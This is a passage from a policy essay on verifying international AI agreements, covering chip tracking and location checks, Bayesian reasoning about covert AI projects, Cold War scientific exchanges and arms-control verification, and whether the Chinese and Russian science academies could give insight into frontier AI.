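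Limits on the flow of data are simpler. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow connection to everything else. The group could still answer users' questions, because text contains little data, but it could not usefully join a large training run, in which chips constantly exchange large sets of corrections to the model.

Chips could also report their own location. A chip would reply to servers in several parts of the world, and because no signal travels faster than light, the time each reply took would limit how far the chip could be from that server. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. Scher and Thiergart doubt that chips can yet protect their keys against a government.

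Baker and colleagues think governments could eventually check compliance with confidence, but they expect people to find ways around the technical layers until much more research is done. Scher and Thiergart also think most of the mechanisms are years away. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives a more optimistic estimate of one to two years for technology to monitor data centres. Its author had recently recommended grants to organisations developing this technology, so he has some stake in its success.

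All the hardware reports only on chips that inspectors have already found. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings. This should work well for chips made after an agreement begins, but existing chips are harder to track. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that around a million would remain unaccounted for even after further work.

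### What a quiet year is worth

Suppose nobody has found a covert project after a year of looking. How much that should reassure an observer depends on how likely a project seemed beforehand, how often the watchers would find a real one, and how often they would raise a false alarm.

The following numbers are invented. Observers initially think there is a 10 per cent chance that a given country has a covert project. If there is one, they have an 80 per cent chance of finding it within a year. If there is no project, they still raise an alarm in 10 per cent of years, perhaps because a cryptocurrency mine looks like an AI site.

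Imagine 1,000 such countries. A hundred have a project, of which the watchers find 80 and miss 20. The other 900 have none, and they produce 90 false alarms and 810 quiet years. The observer's new belief is then:

after a quiet year: 20 ÷ (20 + 810) ≈ 2.4 per cent

after an alarm: 80 ÷ (80 + 90) ≈ 47 per cent

The absence of an alarm is fairly good evidence that a country has no project. An alarm only makes the chance of a project close to even, because countries without one are so much more common. A second alarm would raise that chance to 88 per cent if it came from a completely independent source, but a second newspaper repeating the first one's source would add nothing.

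The result also depends on the starting belief. Someone who began at 50 per cent would still be at 18 per cent after the same quiet year, so two reasonable people can see the same lack of evidence and disagree about policy. The watchers' skill matters too. If they found only 40 per cent of real projects in a year, a quiet year would lower a 10 per cent belief only to 7 per cent.

A project that satellites missed last year because it is inside an ordinary military building will probably be missed again this year. Its location may also hide it from power records and informants, if the base generates its own electricity and nobody leaves without permission. Repeated failures to find a project therefore lower the belief that one exists more slowly than independent yearly tests, which would soon reduce it almost to zero.

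Suppose that a tenth of all covert projects lie in a blind spot shared by every method, where alarms are no more common than in a country with no project. Suppose also that the watchers find enough of the other projects to keep their overall success rate in the first year at 80 per cent.

| Quiet years in a row | Belief if each year is independent | Belief with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
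| 1 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 0.006% | 1.1% |

With the blind spot, the observer's belief in a hidden project stops falling at about 1.1 per cent, however many years pass without finding evidence of one. After five years, it is more than a hundred times higher than in the simple calculation. The observer would learn more from one new method that worked inside the blind spot than from using the old methods for another decade.

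### What odds have people published?

The 80 per cent in the example is a guess, and Koopmanschap and Barten say it is hard to estimate from public information what intelligence agencies can achieve. The available figures mostly describe easier tasks.

According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), the International Atomic Energy Agency aims for about a 90 per cent chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material. The paper applies the same figure to undeclared enrichment, which seems generous, because inspectors can check for diversion by counting the material a government has declared, but they have no such count for a secret plant. The 90 per cent is also a target, not a measured success rate. It would be a fairer model for tracking chips in an inspected data centre than for finding a hidden site.

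Aarne and Petrie calculate the odds of catching someone who tampers with chips at the factory. If testers examine one in every thousand finished chips, chosen at random, they have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one from a batch of 1,000 bad chips. This calculation is reliable because the testers control the sample, but the same method can't give the odds of finding a secret data centre, since nobody can draw a random sample of those.

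The most relevant figure is from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips if they reached an agreement, as Astral Codex Ten reports. China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so 1.5 per cent of them would be about 30,000. That falls within the range that Koopmanschap and Barten say outsiders can't rule out. It is some reassurance that the two results are consistent, because Koopmanschap and Barten used a different method, reasoning from buildings and their appearance.

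However, the group's method relies partly on customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, and those records don't show where a chip goes once a smuggler has it. The top of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips in China is more than five times the bottom, so 98.5 per cent looks optimistic unless Beijing helps to find the chips.

The AI Futures Project also calculates that a hidden project with only the missing 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This estimate depends heavily on how many new training methods reach the hidden project.

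### Is there a secret Chinese programme?

Qian encountered a suspicion in Washington that China has an AI advantage that no benchmark shows. This can mean two things. One is that China's armed forces are using AI in ways they don't announce, and there is good evidence for this. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* describes the Chinese military seeking advanced American-designed chips and using Chinese language models. C4ADS found Chinese universities and research institutes, most with ties to the government and the defence industry, buying restricted Nvidia chips.

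The other possible meaning is a hidden project ahead of DeepSeek, Alibaba and the rest, and perhaps ahead of the Americans. The same evidence supports this much less. C4ADS counted at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, in those purchases between July 2025 and January 2026. If these chips were as fast as the H800s that trained V3, they would need nearly six years to repeat that training. C4ADS considers its count too low, but the true number would have to be at least a thousand times higher to suggest a frontier project.

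The smuggled chips are a better argument, because by Epoch AI's median estimate there are enough of them to fill Colossus, as it was in early 2025, more than three times over. But nearly a hundred shops were offering restricted chips to ordinary customers, which would be unlikely if a single state project had taken most of the smuggled supply. The chips are more likely scattered among many companies and universities, though a minority of them could still supply a sizeable hidden site.

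Researchers at China's top laboratories say they trail American ones by months or more, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). That makes a secret lead inside those companies unlikely. It is weaker evidence about the army, because people at a private company might never hear of a military project. But a large military project would have to recruit from the same small group of specialists, and their former colleagues would probably notice if dozens of them stopped publishing and changed jobs without saying where they had gone.

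Beijing's attitude is harder to use as evidence. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, says the government sees AI as something like electricity, not as a "god-in-a-box" (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks*). A government with that view has less reason to concentrate its resources on one secret project. But Mint quotes a senior Chinese official who calls AI the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States. A government that believed this might well want a hidden project.

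None of this evidence includes a site, a budget or the name of anyone working on a hidden frontier project. Until someone produces one of these, the claim that China has such a project is best treated as possible but unlikely. A country with no hidden project would also produce no evidence of one, so the absence of evidence can't show that China is good at keeping secrets, though people more confident in the claim sometimes read it that way.

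### What physical monitoring can't reach

Perfect knowledge of China's chips would still leave out much of what an observer wants to know, such as training methods, which can fit into a few pages of text. No satellite could have detected the memory savings in DeepSeek's V2, which outsiders knew about only because DeepSeek published the method. If a laboratory kept such a discovery secret, an analyst who counted its chips correctly would still underestimate its models.

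Intentions also leave few physical traces. Chips that serve customers during the day can train a military model at night. A government may also build a large data centre before deciding how to use it, in which case a spy would find no settled intention to discover.

Watching a building also won't show whether the staff tested a model for dangerous abilities, but cooperation could help. Some Nvidia chips already have a protected mode in which two parties can run only code that both have approved, without either seeing the other's secrets. Scher and Thiergart describe how a foreign inspector could use this mode to test a model without being able to copy it. They also warn that the science of such tests is still young, so even a test run honestly may not show that a model is safe. Baker and colleagues add that a developer can follow the exact wording of a technical rule without removing the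 danger that prompted it.

To answer most of these questions, observers need human sources who know the work. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an essay published by the CIA, argues that such sources will matter more because AI will make technical spying cheap while flooding the world with false information. The CIA has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion is consistent with the gaps in physical monitoring. Still, people lie, misremember and know only their own part of the work. Baker and colleagues point out that the value of staff interviews would also depend on how well accomplices can lie.

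## What did academies of sciences reveal across the Cold War divide?

In 1959 the American and Soviet academies of sciences agreed to exchange visitors regularly, a year after their governments had signed a broader cultural agreement. The Soviet side had suggested the clause providing for the academy exchange. Glenn Schweitzer recounts in the National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004) that many American scientists hoped the arrangement would be free of government interference, but it never was. The Soviet academy's institutes belonged to the state, American public money supported the exchanges, and either government could stop a visit by refusing a visa.

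### Who travelled, and what they learned

The first visitors were mostly highly qualified researchers who stayed for up to several weeks. By the late 1960s, stays of up to a year were common. At the peak in the mid-1970s, each side sent 167 person-months of visitors a year, equivalent to about 14 scientists abroad at any time. That fell to 50 person-months in the early 1980s, after cuts at the National Science Foundation, which paid for the American side. The academies had also held 23 joint workshops by 1981, on subjects from mathematics to the life sciences.

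In 1977 a panel under Carl Kaysen of Princeton reviewed answers from more than 100 American participants and concluded that Americans had probably taught their Soviet colleagues more than they had learned from them. The panel still thought the programme worthwhile, partly because it let Americans follow developments in Soviet science. Visitors could meet people and see facilities and databases that were otherwise closed to them because of secrecy. When the US government later moved its few analysts of Soviet civilian science to other work, it came to rely on academics who had taken part in academy activities.

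Outsiders could judge Soviet science field by field. For example, a 1985 White House comparison put the Soviet Union level with the United States in mathematics, laser physics and several kinds of theoretical physics, and behind in computer science and much experimental work.

American visas increasingly limited which laboratories visiting Soviet scientists could enter and what their hosts could discuss. Some hosts protested, with little success, that America would gain from the visits because their own work was already in print while the Soviet work was largely unknown. The FBI watched Soviet visitors more and more openly, and Americans in the Soviet Union reported interference from security officials there. In 1982 a panel led by Dale Corson of Cornell found that Moscow had given some exchange visitors information-gathering assignments outside their agreed fields, but judged that universities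 and open science accounted for an insignificant part of the technology leaking to the Soviet Union.

According to other evaluations, so little leaked because the academies had hardly cooperated in areas of military significance. This also limited what Americans could learn about Soviet military work. An American who spent a year at a Soviet mathematics institute would come home knowing which mathematicians were good and what they were working on, but probably nothing about missiles.

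Boycotts also reduced the American academy's influence over its Soviet counterpart. After the Soviet government exiled the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov in January 1980, the American academy suspended joint workshops for five years, though individual visits continued. By 1985 its council had realised that its contacts were too weak to persuade the Soviet academy to help persecuted scientists, and it restored the wider programme while Sakharov was still in exile.

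### Private talks on arms control

The American academy exempted one new activity from the suspension, private talks with Soviet scientists. These had been proposed by its Committee on International Security and Arms Control, set up in 1980. The Bukovsky Archive's *US and Soviet Academies of Science* (2016) translates the top-secret December 1980 decision in which the Communist Party's leadership agreed to preliminary talks. The Soviet academy had to clear its delegates and their instructions with the Foreign Ministry and a party department, then send both to the Central Committee for confirmation.

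The Americans were therefore not hearing independent scientists speak freely. But if the party had approved the delegates' remarks in advance, those remarks were a better guide to official thinking than one professor's views would have been. The two committees began regular meetings in January 1982 and had held 30 by 2004.

Wang (2019) reports in *Controlled Exchanges* that the committees issued no communiqués, joint statements or public reports, and that the Americans kept their government informed. This privacy encouraged frankness, but it also makes the results hard to assess. Wolfgang Panofsky, the physicist who chaired the American committee in the late 1980s, credited an earlier group with helping to convince Moscow that limits on offensive and defensive weapons belonged together, which led to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. That group was the Soviet-American Disarmament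 Study, which Paul Doty of Harvard had chaired from 1963, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *RG XXI-B*. Panofsky knew the history well, but he made the claim while trying to persuade Chinese scientists to start similar talks.

The Pugwash conferences had brought scientists from both blocs together since 1957, with no academy in charge. Panofsky distinguished them from his committee because they also tried to influence public opinion. The same people often took part in both. According to the National Security Archive, Mikhail Millionshchikov, who chaired the Soviet Pugwash committee, was also a vice-chairman of the Soviet academy and a former deputy director of the Kurchatov Institute, a leading nuclear research centre. In discussions that grew out of Pugwash, the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov and the American weapons physicist Richard Garwin talked about cutting each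 country's arsenal to 2,000 and later 1,000 warheads, when the two countries had about 50,000 between them. Pugwash produced few measurements, but some of the scientists who later arranged inspections already knew each other through it.

### The Chinese talks

When Panofsky's committee proposed similar talks in China, the Chinese Academy of Sciences replied that, as a civilian body, it was not the proper partner. Panofsky had more success through personal contacts. He was advising China on a particle accelerator, and his friend T. D. Lee, a Chinese American Nobel laureate, knew Zhu Guangya, the technical leader of China's nuclear weapons project. In May 1988 Panofsky met about 30 Chinese scientists and analysts, including the chief designer of the Chinese hydrogen bomb. Zhu did not attend, but Lee arranged for the two men to have lunch the next day.

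Zhu had to get clearance from the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, before the talks could begin. Hu Side, one of the Chinese participants, recalled in 2012 that they reported to Zhu every night during the first formal meeting, in October 1988. Zhu then suggested which questions to ask and what opinions to express.

Even under this supervision, the Americans learned things that were not in official statements. Hu explained that Chinese weapons designers saw little value in a treaty banning only larger tests, because they could still do much of the important work with small ones. The Americans also heard privately that China had softened its conditions for joining arms-control talks, though the Chinese side wasn't ready to discuss numbers. China's public position was still that the superpowers must first make deep cuts and stop testing, producing and deploying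 nuclear weapons.

China's weapons scientists stayed loyal to their own programme while talking to foreigners. After Washington proposed a complete test ban in 1992, Zhu and his colleagues persuaded their government to speed up its remaining tests. China announced a moratorium hours after the last one, in July 1996, and signed the test-ban treaty that year. Panofsky and Garwin thought the talks had helped bring China into arms-control treaties. That is plausible, but Wang points out that closed Chinese archives make it hard to judge.

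### American seismometers near Semipalatinsk

Under a 1986 agreement with the Soviet academy, American scientists got much closer to a weapons site. Seismometers can record the waves from an underground nuclear explosion thousands of kilometres away. The argument in the 1980s was about detecting small tests and explosions that a cheating government might muffle by setting them off in a large cavity. The 1963 test ban had left underground tests legal because the Soviet Union refused an American demand for up to five inspections a year. When Mikhail Gorbachev unilaterally stopped Soviet testing in the summer of 1985, the Reagan administration called the halt propaganda that nobody could verify.

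Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, wanted to put seismometers around both countries' test sites. In *Thomas B. Cochran Oral History* (2026), he recalls that writing to the two leaders did not work because a Soviet diplomat insisted that the letters also call on Reagan to stop testing. The academy was more useful. *An appreciation* (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025) reports that Velikhov, by then one of the academy's vice-presidents, had already said in October 1985 that Moscow would accept foreign seismometers around its main test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Velikhov and Frank von Hippel of Princeton organised a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, and on 28 May Velikhov signed an agreement with the NRDC.

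Accounts differ on whether Velikhov had government approval when he signed the agreement. In a talk published as *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, Cochran (1987) said that he did. Nearly 40 years later, Cochran said that Velikhov had gone ahead without all the permissions he needed and never got them. The CPSU Central Committee's resolution *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986) does not fully support either version. It approves the project and puts Velikhov in charge of the Soviet side, but it is dated 9 July, the day the first station opened. It refers to a memorandum of 25 June from six senior figures, including the foreign and defence ministers. Velikhov therefore seems to have signed first and won formal approval six weeks later, despite strong opposition in the Politburo, the party's top committee.

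The resolution also ordered an interview in *Pravda* and a television report, so publicity was part of the purpose from the start. One of the American seismologists suspected this, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Seismology Experts*, but thought the measurements would be valuable anyway.

The Americans reached Moscow in early July with 20 tons of equipment and learned they had no permission to go to the site. Cochran and the academician Vladimir Keilis-Borok then drafted a memorandum saying that recording nuclear tests was "not necessary" for the research. After that concession, the team could travel. By the end of August, American and Soviet seismologists were running three stations about 200 kilometres from the test site. They later placed more sensitive instruments in boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep, away from surface noise.

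Cochran had told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that he expected Moscow to let the instruments keep running if it resumed testing. When Soviet testing resumed in February 1987, a military official flew to each station a few days before every test, and the staff shut down and sealed the equipment. They could switch it on again the day after the test, but getting back to the stations took so long that the equipment was off for about half of the first two months. It would not have recorded a small secret test during one of those gaps. However, the NRDC did begin receiving formal advance notice of Soviet tests, which Moscow had not previously announced at all.

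The stations recorded background noise, earthquakes, industrial explosions and American tests in Nevada. These recordings helped show how small a test such stations could detect. Three seismologists had argued that 40 stations, 25 of them inside the Soviet Union, could enforce a ban on tests above about one kiloton, even if a country cheated by testing in an underground cavity to muffle the blast. Early data from Kazakhstan fitted their assumptions about how quiet the sites were and how well seismic waves travelled.

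One of the three, Charles Archambeau, was the project's scientific adviser, and the NRDC had announced in advance that it meant to show verification was no obstacle to a ban. A test on known explosions was therefore useful. In September 1987 the two teams set off chemical charges near the test site, one of them 10 tons (0.01 kilotons), to check the stations' sensitivity.

### Had Moscow broken the 150-kiloton limit?

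The Kazakh data also bore on an American accusation. An unratified treaty limited tests to 150 kilotons, and Washington said that Soviet tests had probably exceeded this. Seismologists estimate the yield of an explosion, Y, in kilotons, from the magnitude of its waves, m:

m = a + b log₁₀ Y

The constant *b* is about 0.75, and *a* depends on the rock. The deep rock under Kazakhstan absorbs less of the wave than the rock under Nevada, so a bomb of the same size produces a higher magnitude in Kazakhstan. Analysts who use too low a value of *a* will overestimate the size of Soviet bombs. If their value were 0.2 too low, for example, they would estimate a 150-kiloton test at about 280 kilotons.

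The stations offered a way to measure the correction. A wave going from Nevada to Kazakhstan loses as much strength as one going the other way, and the US government knew the true yields of its own tests. Comparing those yields with the waves recorded in Kazakhstan would show how much the rock absorbed. Cochran reported in 1987 that the preliminary analysis was consistent with Soviet compliance. He was campaigning for a test ban, but he could point to a separate review by the seismologist Lynn Sykes, which found a larger correction than the US government had used.

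The American government also put up obstacles. It told Soviet seismologists that they could visit the planned Nevada stations only if they first watched an American test and a demonstration of a rival method of measuring yields. They refused, so the two teams worked in California and chose the Nevada sites from slides, maps and rock samples. According to another report in the Los Angeles Times (1986), officials imposed the condition because the visitors did not represent the Soviet government.

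The project affected politics before it had produced much science. On 8 August 1986, a month after the first station opened, Representative Edward Markey showed its first recording to the House of Representatives. The House voted for a one-year halt to tests above one kiloton if the Soviet moratorium continued. The recording weakened the argument that Moscow would never allow inspectors in, though a few weeks of data could hardly settle whether the detection problem was solved. Congress did not order an end to American testing until 1992.

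### A warhead on the Black Sea

Velikhov also took American visitors, including three congressmen, to a disputed radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1987. The Pentagon had feared that the radar would direct missile interceptors. The visitors could measure the spacing of its receivers, and Cochran concluded from this that its wavelength was too long for that purpose. The radar still breached the ABM treaty because it stood far inland, and the Soviet Union began to demolish it about three years later.

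In July 1989 the academy and the NRDC measured the radiation from a real nuclear warhead. The two governments were arguing over nuclear cruise missiles on ships, and critics said nobody could verify a ban on them. Soviet scientists disagreed about how far away a detector could find a warhead. One academician claimed it could do so from kilometres away, while a joint Soviet-American study calculated a range of tens of metres for an unshielded warhead.

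The Soviet navy anchored the cruiser *Slava* off Yalta with a single nuclear missile in its launch tubes. Cochran (2011) reports in *The Black Sea Experiment* that Gorbachev had ordered the military to provide the warhead over the objections of Yuli Khariton, who directed a weapons laboratory. Cochran heard this from von Hippel, who heard it from Khariton, so the account is second-hand, but Khariton had little reason to invent a story in which he was overruled. The evening before the experiment, the Americans learned that they could measure for only ten minutes. They added set-up and calibration periods and collected about 24 minutes of data while a KGB officer stood over them.

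Each radioactive material gives off gamma rays with its own set of energies, and the American detector could tell these energies apart. It identified uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the essential materials of nuclear weapons. It also found a trace of another substance, which showed that the uranium had been through a reactor before enrichment.

| Equipment | Position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American germanium gamma-ray detector | 70 cm from the centre of the warhead | Identified uranium and plutonium |
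| Soviet neutron detectors in helicopters | Flying past the ship | Detected plutonium from about 70 metres |
| Three portable Soviet gamma-ray detectors | Not given | Added nothing to the American results |
| Soviet detector on a truck | On a vessel alongside | Detected the ship's steel but not the warhead |
| Soviet gamma-ray "telescope" | On shore | Detected nothing at that distance |

The results supported the joint study and suggested that the claim about kilometres was wrong. They also showed that shielding or a nearby reactor could hide a warhead from these detectors, so a country could cheat. Months later, the Americans learned something they had not come for, when staff at the Kurchatov Institute told Cochran that the Soviet Union used the helicopter system to spy on American ships.

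Khariton had some reason to worry about secrets. The NRDC team concluded that such a short measurement could not reveal the warhead's design, but Russian weapons laboratories disagreed. An American weapons laboratory later compared the data with its own library of designs and reportedly worked out the general type of warhead.

The US government had opposed the experiment, as Cochran (1989) complained that autumn. Two years later, both countries withdrew such weapons from their surface ships without a verification system. The experiment may have improved the political mood, but the two governments did not wait for a solution to the detection problem it had addressed.

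### What made these openings possible

The academy exchange had run for 27 years before an American instrument got near a Soviet weapons site. That changed because Gorbachev wanted a test ban and had made openness a public policy. Without him, objectors in the Politburo and in Khariton's laboratory would probably have blocked the access.

The visitors could also measure seismic waves and gamma rays, which didn't depend on what the hosts wanted to show. A data centre's heat, by contrast, doesn't reveal what its chips are doing. The hosts still decided where the instruments stood and when they ran, so the Americans could trust the readings but not assume that they were complete.

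Velikhov also advised the Central Committee on advanced weapons and had known Gorbachev for years. Around 1980 he had helped to review a Soviet plan for missile interceptors in orbit. His position allowed him to promise a foreign physicist access to a warship and keep that promise, which few academicians anywhere could do. In China, too, the academy received the invitation first, but the useful partner was the head of the weapons project.

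### The programme that academicians helped to hide

Scientists close to a secret programme know about it, but they aren't necessarily free to discuss it and sometimes have a strong reason not to. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, a few months after its leaders had approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. The programme violated the treaty from the day the treaty took effect in 1975. The historian Milton Leitenberg told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) that a small group of senior academy scientists was among the main forces keeping the programme going, along with a military directorate and senior arms industry officials. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who like Velikhov was a vice-president of the academy, reportedly persuaded Leonid Brezhnev that the weapons were necessary.

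Much of the Soviet biological weapons work went on under cover of Biopreparat, a state pharmaceutical agency. *Biohazard*, by its former first deputy chief, Alibek, describes more than 40 sites in Russia and Kazakhstan and names the academy among the institutions involved. Visitors had no instrument that could detect weapons work there as a seismometer detects a nuclear test. The same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and it gives off no signal that distinguishes the two from a distance.

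Exchanges with the Soviet academy included the life sciences throughout these years. The 1985 White House comparison rated Soviet molecular biology as weaker than American, though probably catching up. That may have been a fair judgement of the open research, but it gave no indication of the Soviet biological weapons programme, which *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Federation of American Scientists) calls by far the largest that any country has undertaken.

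Western intelligence first learned the extent of the Soviet biological weapons programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, who had worked in it and defected to Britain in 1989. He described a network of secret laboratories with several thousand staff (Wright 2001, *Vladimir Pasechnik*). American and British leaders then challenged Gorbachev, who had ordered the warhead onto the *Slava* that same year. Before then, a foreign scientist who asked the academy's leaders about biological weapons would have been asking some of the people responsible for hiding them.

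## Could the Chinese and Russian academies give a view of frontier AI today?

Evgeny Velikhov could offer American seismologists a place near a Soviet test site because he was a leader of the Soviet academy and an adviser to the Communist Party. A similar opening in AI would require someone with that kind of standing today. The table compares the Chinese and Russian academies with the two Western ones that seem most likely to approach them.

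| Academy | Legal status | Its own laboratories | Links to government | Links to AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | Public institution directly under China's cabinet, the State Council | 104 institutes (2021 figure) and three universities | The state funds it and appoints its president | Trains models of its own; two of its researchers were behind the chip maker Cambricon |
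| Russian Academy of Sciences | State institution with a federal budget | Lost control of its institutes in 2013 | Russia's president must confirm its elected head | Through individual members and its former institutes |
| US National Academy of Sciences | Private non-profit body with a charter from Congress | None | Advises the government, which pays for many of its studies | Through individual members |
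| Royal Society (Britain) | Independent charity with a royal charter | None | Advises the government and distributes public research money | Through individual fellows, such as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind |

Only the Chinese academy could show visitors its own AI laboratories. It has 104 institutes, according to a Royal Society (2021) note on talks between the two academies. Fellows of the Royal Society who work on AI are mostly at universities or companies. The society can't open these to a Chinese guest, but it can offer introductions.

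The Chinese academy also does joint research with foreigners, which can reveal more than a conference. In August 2025 one of its computing centres began work with a South African institute on an AI platform for scientific discovery, according to the Computer Network Information Center's *Kick-off Meeting of the Joint Application Research Project on AI Platform* (2025). The South Africans will learn how the centre writes software and perhaps what hardware the software runs on, although a platform for scientists is very different from a frontier model.

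The Russian academy used to have a similar reach. In June 2013 the government suddenly introduced a bill to merge it with the academies of medicine and agriculture and take away its institutes and their buildings. A new federal agency took charge of the institutes, and the science ministry replaced that agency in 2018. The academy still reviews the institutes' research, and academicians still run many of them, so it still has ties to them. But its president can no longer open an institute to foreigners on his own authority. The current president, Gennady Krasnikov, made his career in the Russian chip industry. He must know a good deal about chips, one of Russia's main weaknesses in AI, but he has strong reasons not to discuss them with foreigners.

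### How close are academicians to the frontier?

The Chinese academy does much of its AI research at the Institute of Automation in Beijing. In 2021 the institute launched Zidong Taichu, a family of models for text, images and sound, which it developed with Huawei's chips and software. In 2025 one of its teams released SpikingBrain, whose design imitates nerve cells that stay silent most of the time. The team built the smaller version from the weights of one of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 7 billion parameters, and trained it on about 150 billion more tokens. By the usual formula, that extra training took:

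6 × (7 × 10^9) × (150 × 10^9) ≈ 6.3 × 10^21 FLOP

Moonshot used nearly 500 times as much for Kimi K2. SpikingBrain is still interesting, partly because the team trained it on chips from MetaX, a Chinese company. But a researcher can do work like this without using a frontier developer's cluster.

The academy may be a better source on chips than on models. Cambricon, one of China's leading designers of AI chips, grew out of research by two brothers at the academy's Institute of Computing Technology. People at the institute probably know which Chinese chips work well in practice and which ones engineers try to avoid, information that customs records and satellite images don't provide.

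Companies build the leading Chinese and Russian models, while academies elect people for long records of published research. Much of China's top AI talent emerged only after ChatGPT, mostly at big technology companies and start-ups, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). A 30-year-old who plans training runs at DeepSeek is therefore very unlikely to be an academician, but may have studied under one. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner and member of the Chinese academy, has taught some of the country's best computing students at Tsinghua University for two decades. Someone like Yao could tell a foreign colleague which former students are good and where they went, but he might not know what they are training, because they have no obligation to tell him.

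On AI safety, an obvious person to approach is Yi Zeng of the Institute of Automation. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists him as director of the academy's centre for AI ethics and governance, a member of a United Nations advisory body on AI, and a signatory of three joint statements by Chinese and Western scientists. He also heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. According to AIR Net's *The Role and Mission of Researchers in AI Development and Governance* (2025), that institute studies long-term risks from AI and contributes to national strategy, and one of its stated aims is to amplify China's voice. Zeng is therefore well placed to explain how Chinese officials think about AI risk and to pass a foreign warning on to them, but these posts do not give him access to anything Alibaba or DeepSeek has not released.

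Russian academicians are probably even further from the frontier. Sber and Yandex train the models, but the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming, one of the institutes the Russian academy lost, has a centre for trustworthy AI, and its staff could discuss which failures worry them.

### What the 2020 talks revealed

The Royal Society and the Chinese academy held two days of online talks about AI in September 2020. China's AI industry has gone in a clear direction in the six years since, so the published note can be checked against it to see what such contact reveals.

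The note contains little information about Chinese AI. It doesn't name any participants or Chinese companies, and its account of Chinese policy mainly repeats the goals of a 2017 national plan, which was already public. It does mention that scientists in China were trying to give AI "cognitive empathy", which they hoped would make it safer, and that researchers from both countries were studying the risks of AGI with a centre at Cambridge.

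At a meeting in Beijing five years later, Zeng was still calling for research on cognitive empathy, according to ANSO (2025), the science alliance that organised the meeting. But the note was a poor guide to the Chinese frontier. In it, the scientists describe a trend towards smaller models trained on less data, and expect brain-inspired designs to save energy. They don't mention large language models, although OpenAI had published GPT-3 four months before the talks, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced its first Wudao model a month before the note came out. The scientists probably weren't hiding anything, but they described the work they knew best, which was their own, and DeepSeek's founders took a different approach.

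The talks also conveyed official views. Burnett (2021), in *A China UK dialogue on artificial intelligence*, recalls Chinese colleagues explaining how health tracking had benefited the citizens of Beijing. According to the Royal Society's note, the Chinese government is responsible for protecting the data behind the health codes that people carried on their phones during the pandemic. In June 2022 officials in Zhengzhou used those codes to stop bank customers from protesting. The British participants could not have known in 2020 whether their colleagues believed what they said about the system or felt obliged to say it.

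Burnett came away convinced that there was "serious commitment from China" to its AI goals. He was right, and that judgement may have been more useful than anything in the note, but it is hard to pass on to someone who wasn't there.

### What the academies do together now

The current joint work on AI that these academies describe publicly is mostly about how society or scientists should use AI. None of it aims to monitor AI development in any country.

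The InterAcademy Partnership, which has 153 member academies, gave science advice in 2025 on sexual harassment in academia, wildfires, climate policy, biosecurity and urban health, according to its annual report for that year. AI came up in a workshop on wildfire modelling and in one session of a conference in Cairo, where speakers discussed education, research, farming and health care. The partnership's biosecurity group also covers emerging technologies and was still choosing its priorities, so it could take up the risk that AI helps people make biological weapons.

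The academies of the G7 and G20 countries issue joint statements before their leaders' summits. The National Academies' *Joint Science Academies Statements on Global Issues* lists these statements back to 2005. Two of them, from 2019 and 2024, have AI in their titles, and both came from the G7 academies, which include neither China's nor Russia's. In the second, the G7 Science Academies (2024) warn that powerful AI systems may pose risks to the public and urge governments to set enforceable standards for AI-generated content. The academies were advising governments rather than gathering information. The G7 academies' subjects for 2026 are the Arctic, satellites and brain health, according to the Royal Society's *G7 science academies release 2026 statements on addressing global challenges* (2026).

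China and Russia do take part in the G20 group, Science20 (S20). The programme for its online meeting on climate change in September 2025 gave each academy three minutes for final remarks (S20 South Africa, 2025). The American academy runs the group in 2026, so it already meets its Chinese and Russian counterparts without setting up anything new. By August, however, it had listed no S20 statement for the year, on AI or anything else.

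A newer network, the International Research Network on AI Development and Governance (AIR Net), sounds closer to what monitoring would need. It began work in Beijing on 29 October 2025, and Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge co-chair it. AIR Net belongs to ANSO, an alliance of scientific organisations that the Chinese academy and 36 other institutions started in 2018, according to *Forging a Shared Future Through Global Collaboration* (Long, 2025). Scholars join AIR Net as individuals, so it isn't a network of academies. Its stated work is research and reports on AI for good, AI safety and sharing AI's benefits, especially with poorer countries.

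AIR Net's membership list suggests that it had a limited view of frontier AI. None of the 39 people on it, including advisers, is listed with a post at DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Z.ai. One member is from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which trains its own models. The only Russian, Anna Abramova, is from MGIMO, the Russian foreign ministry's university, not the Russian academy. At the launch she spoke about AI's effect on trade and the lack of common rules.

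The founding statement does say researchers must "anticipate, identify, and report ethical risks in a timely manner". It doesn't say whom they should report to, or whether that includes colleagues abroad. A second English version published alongside it uses "warn of" instead of "report", so the wording is a weak basis for any duty to disclose.

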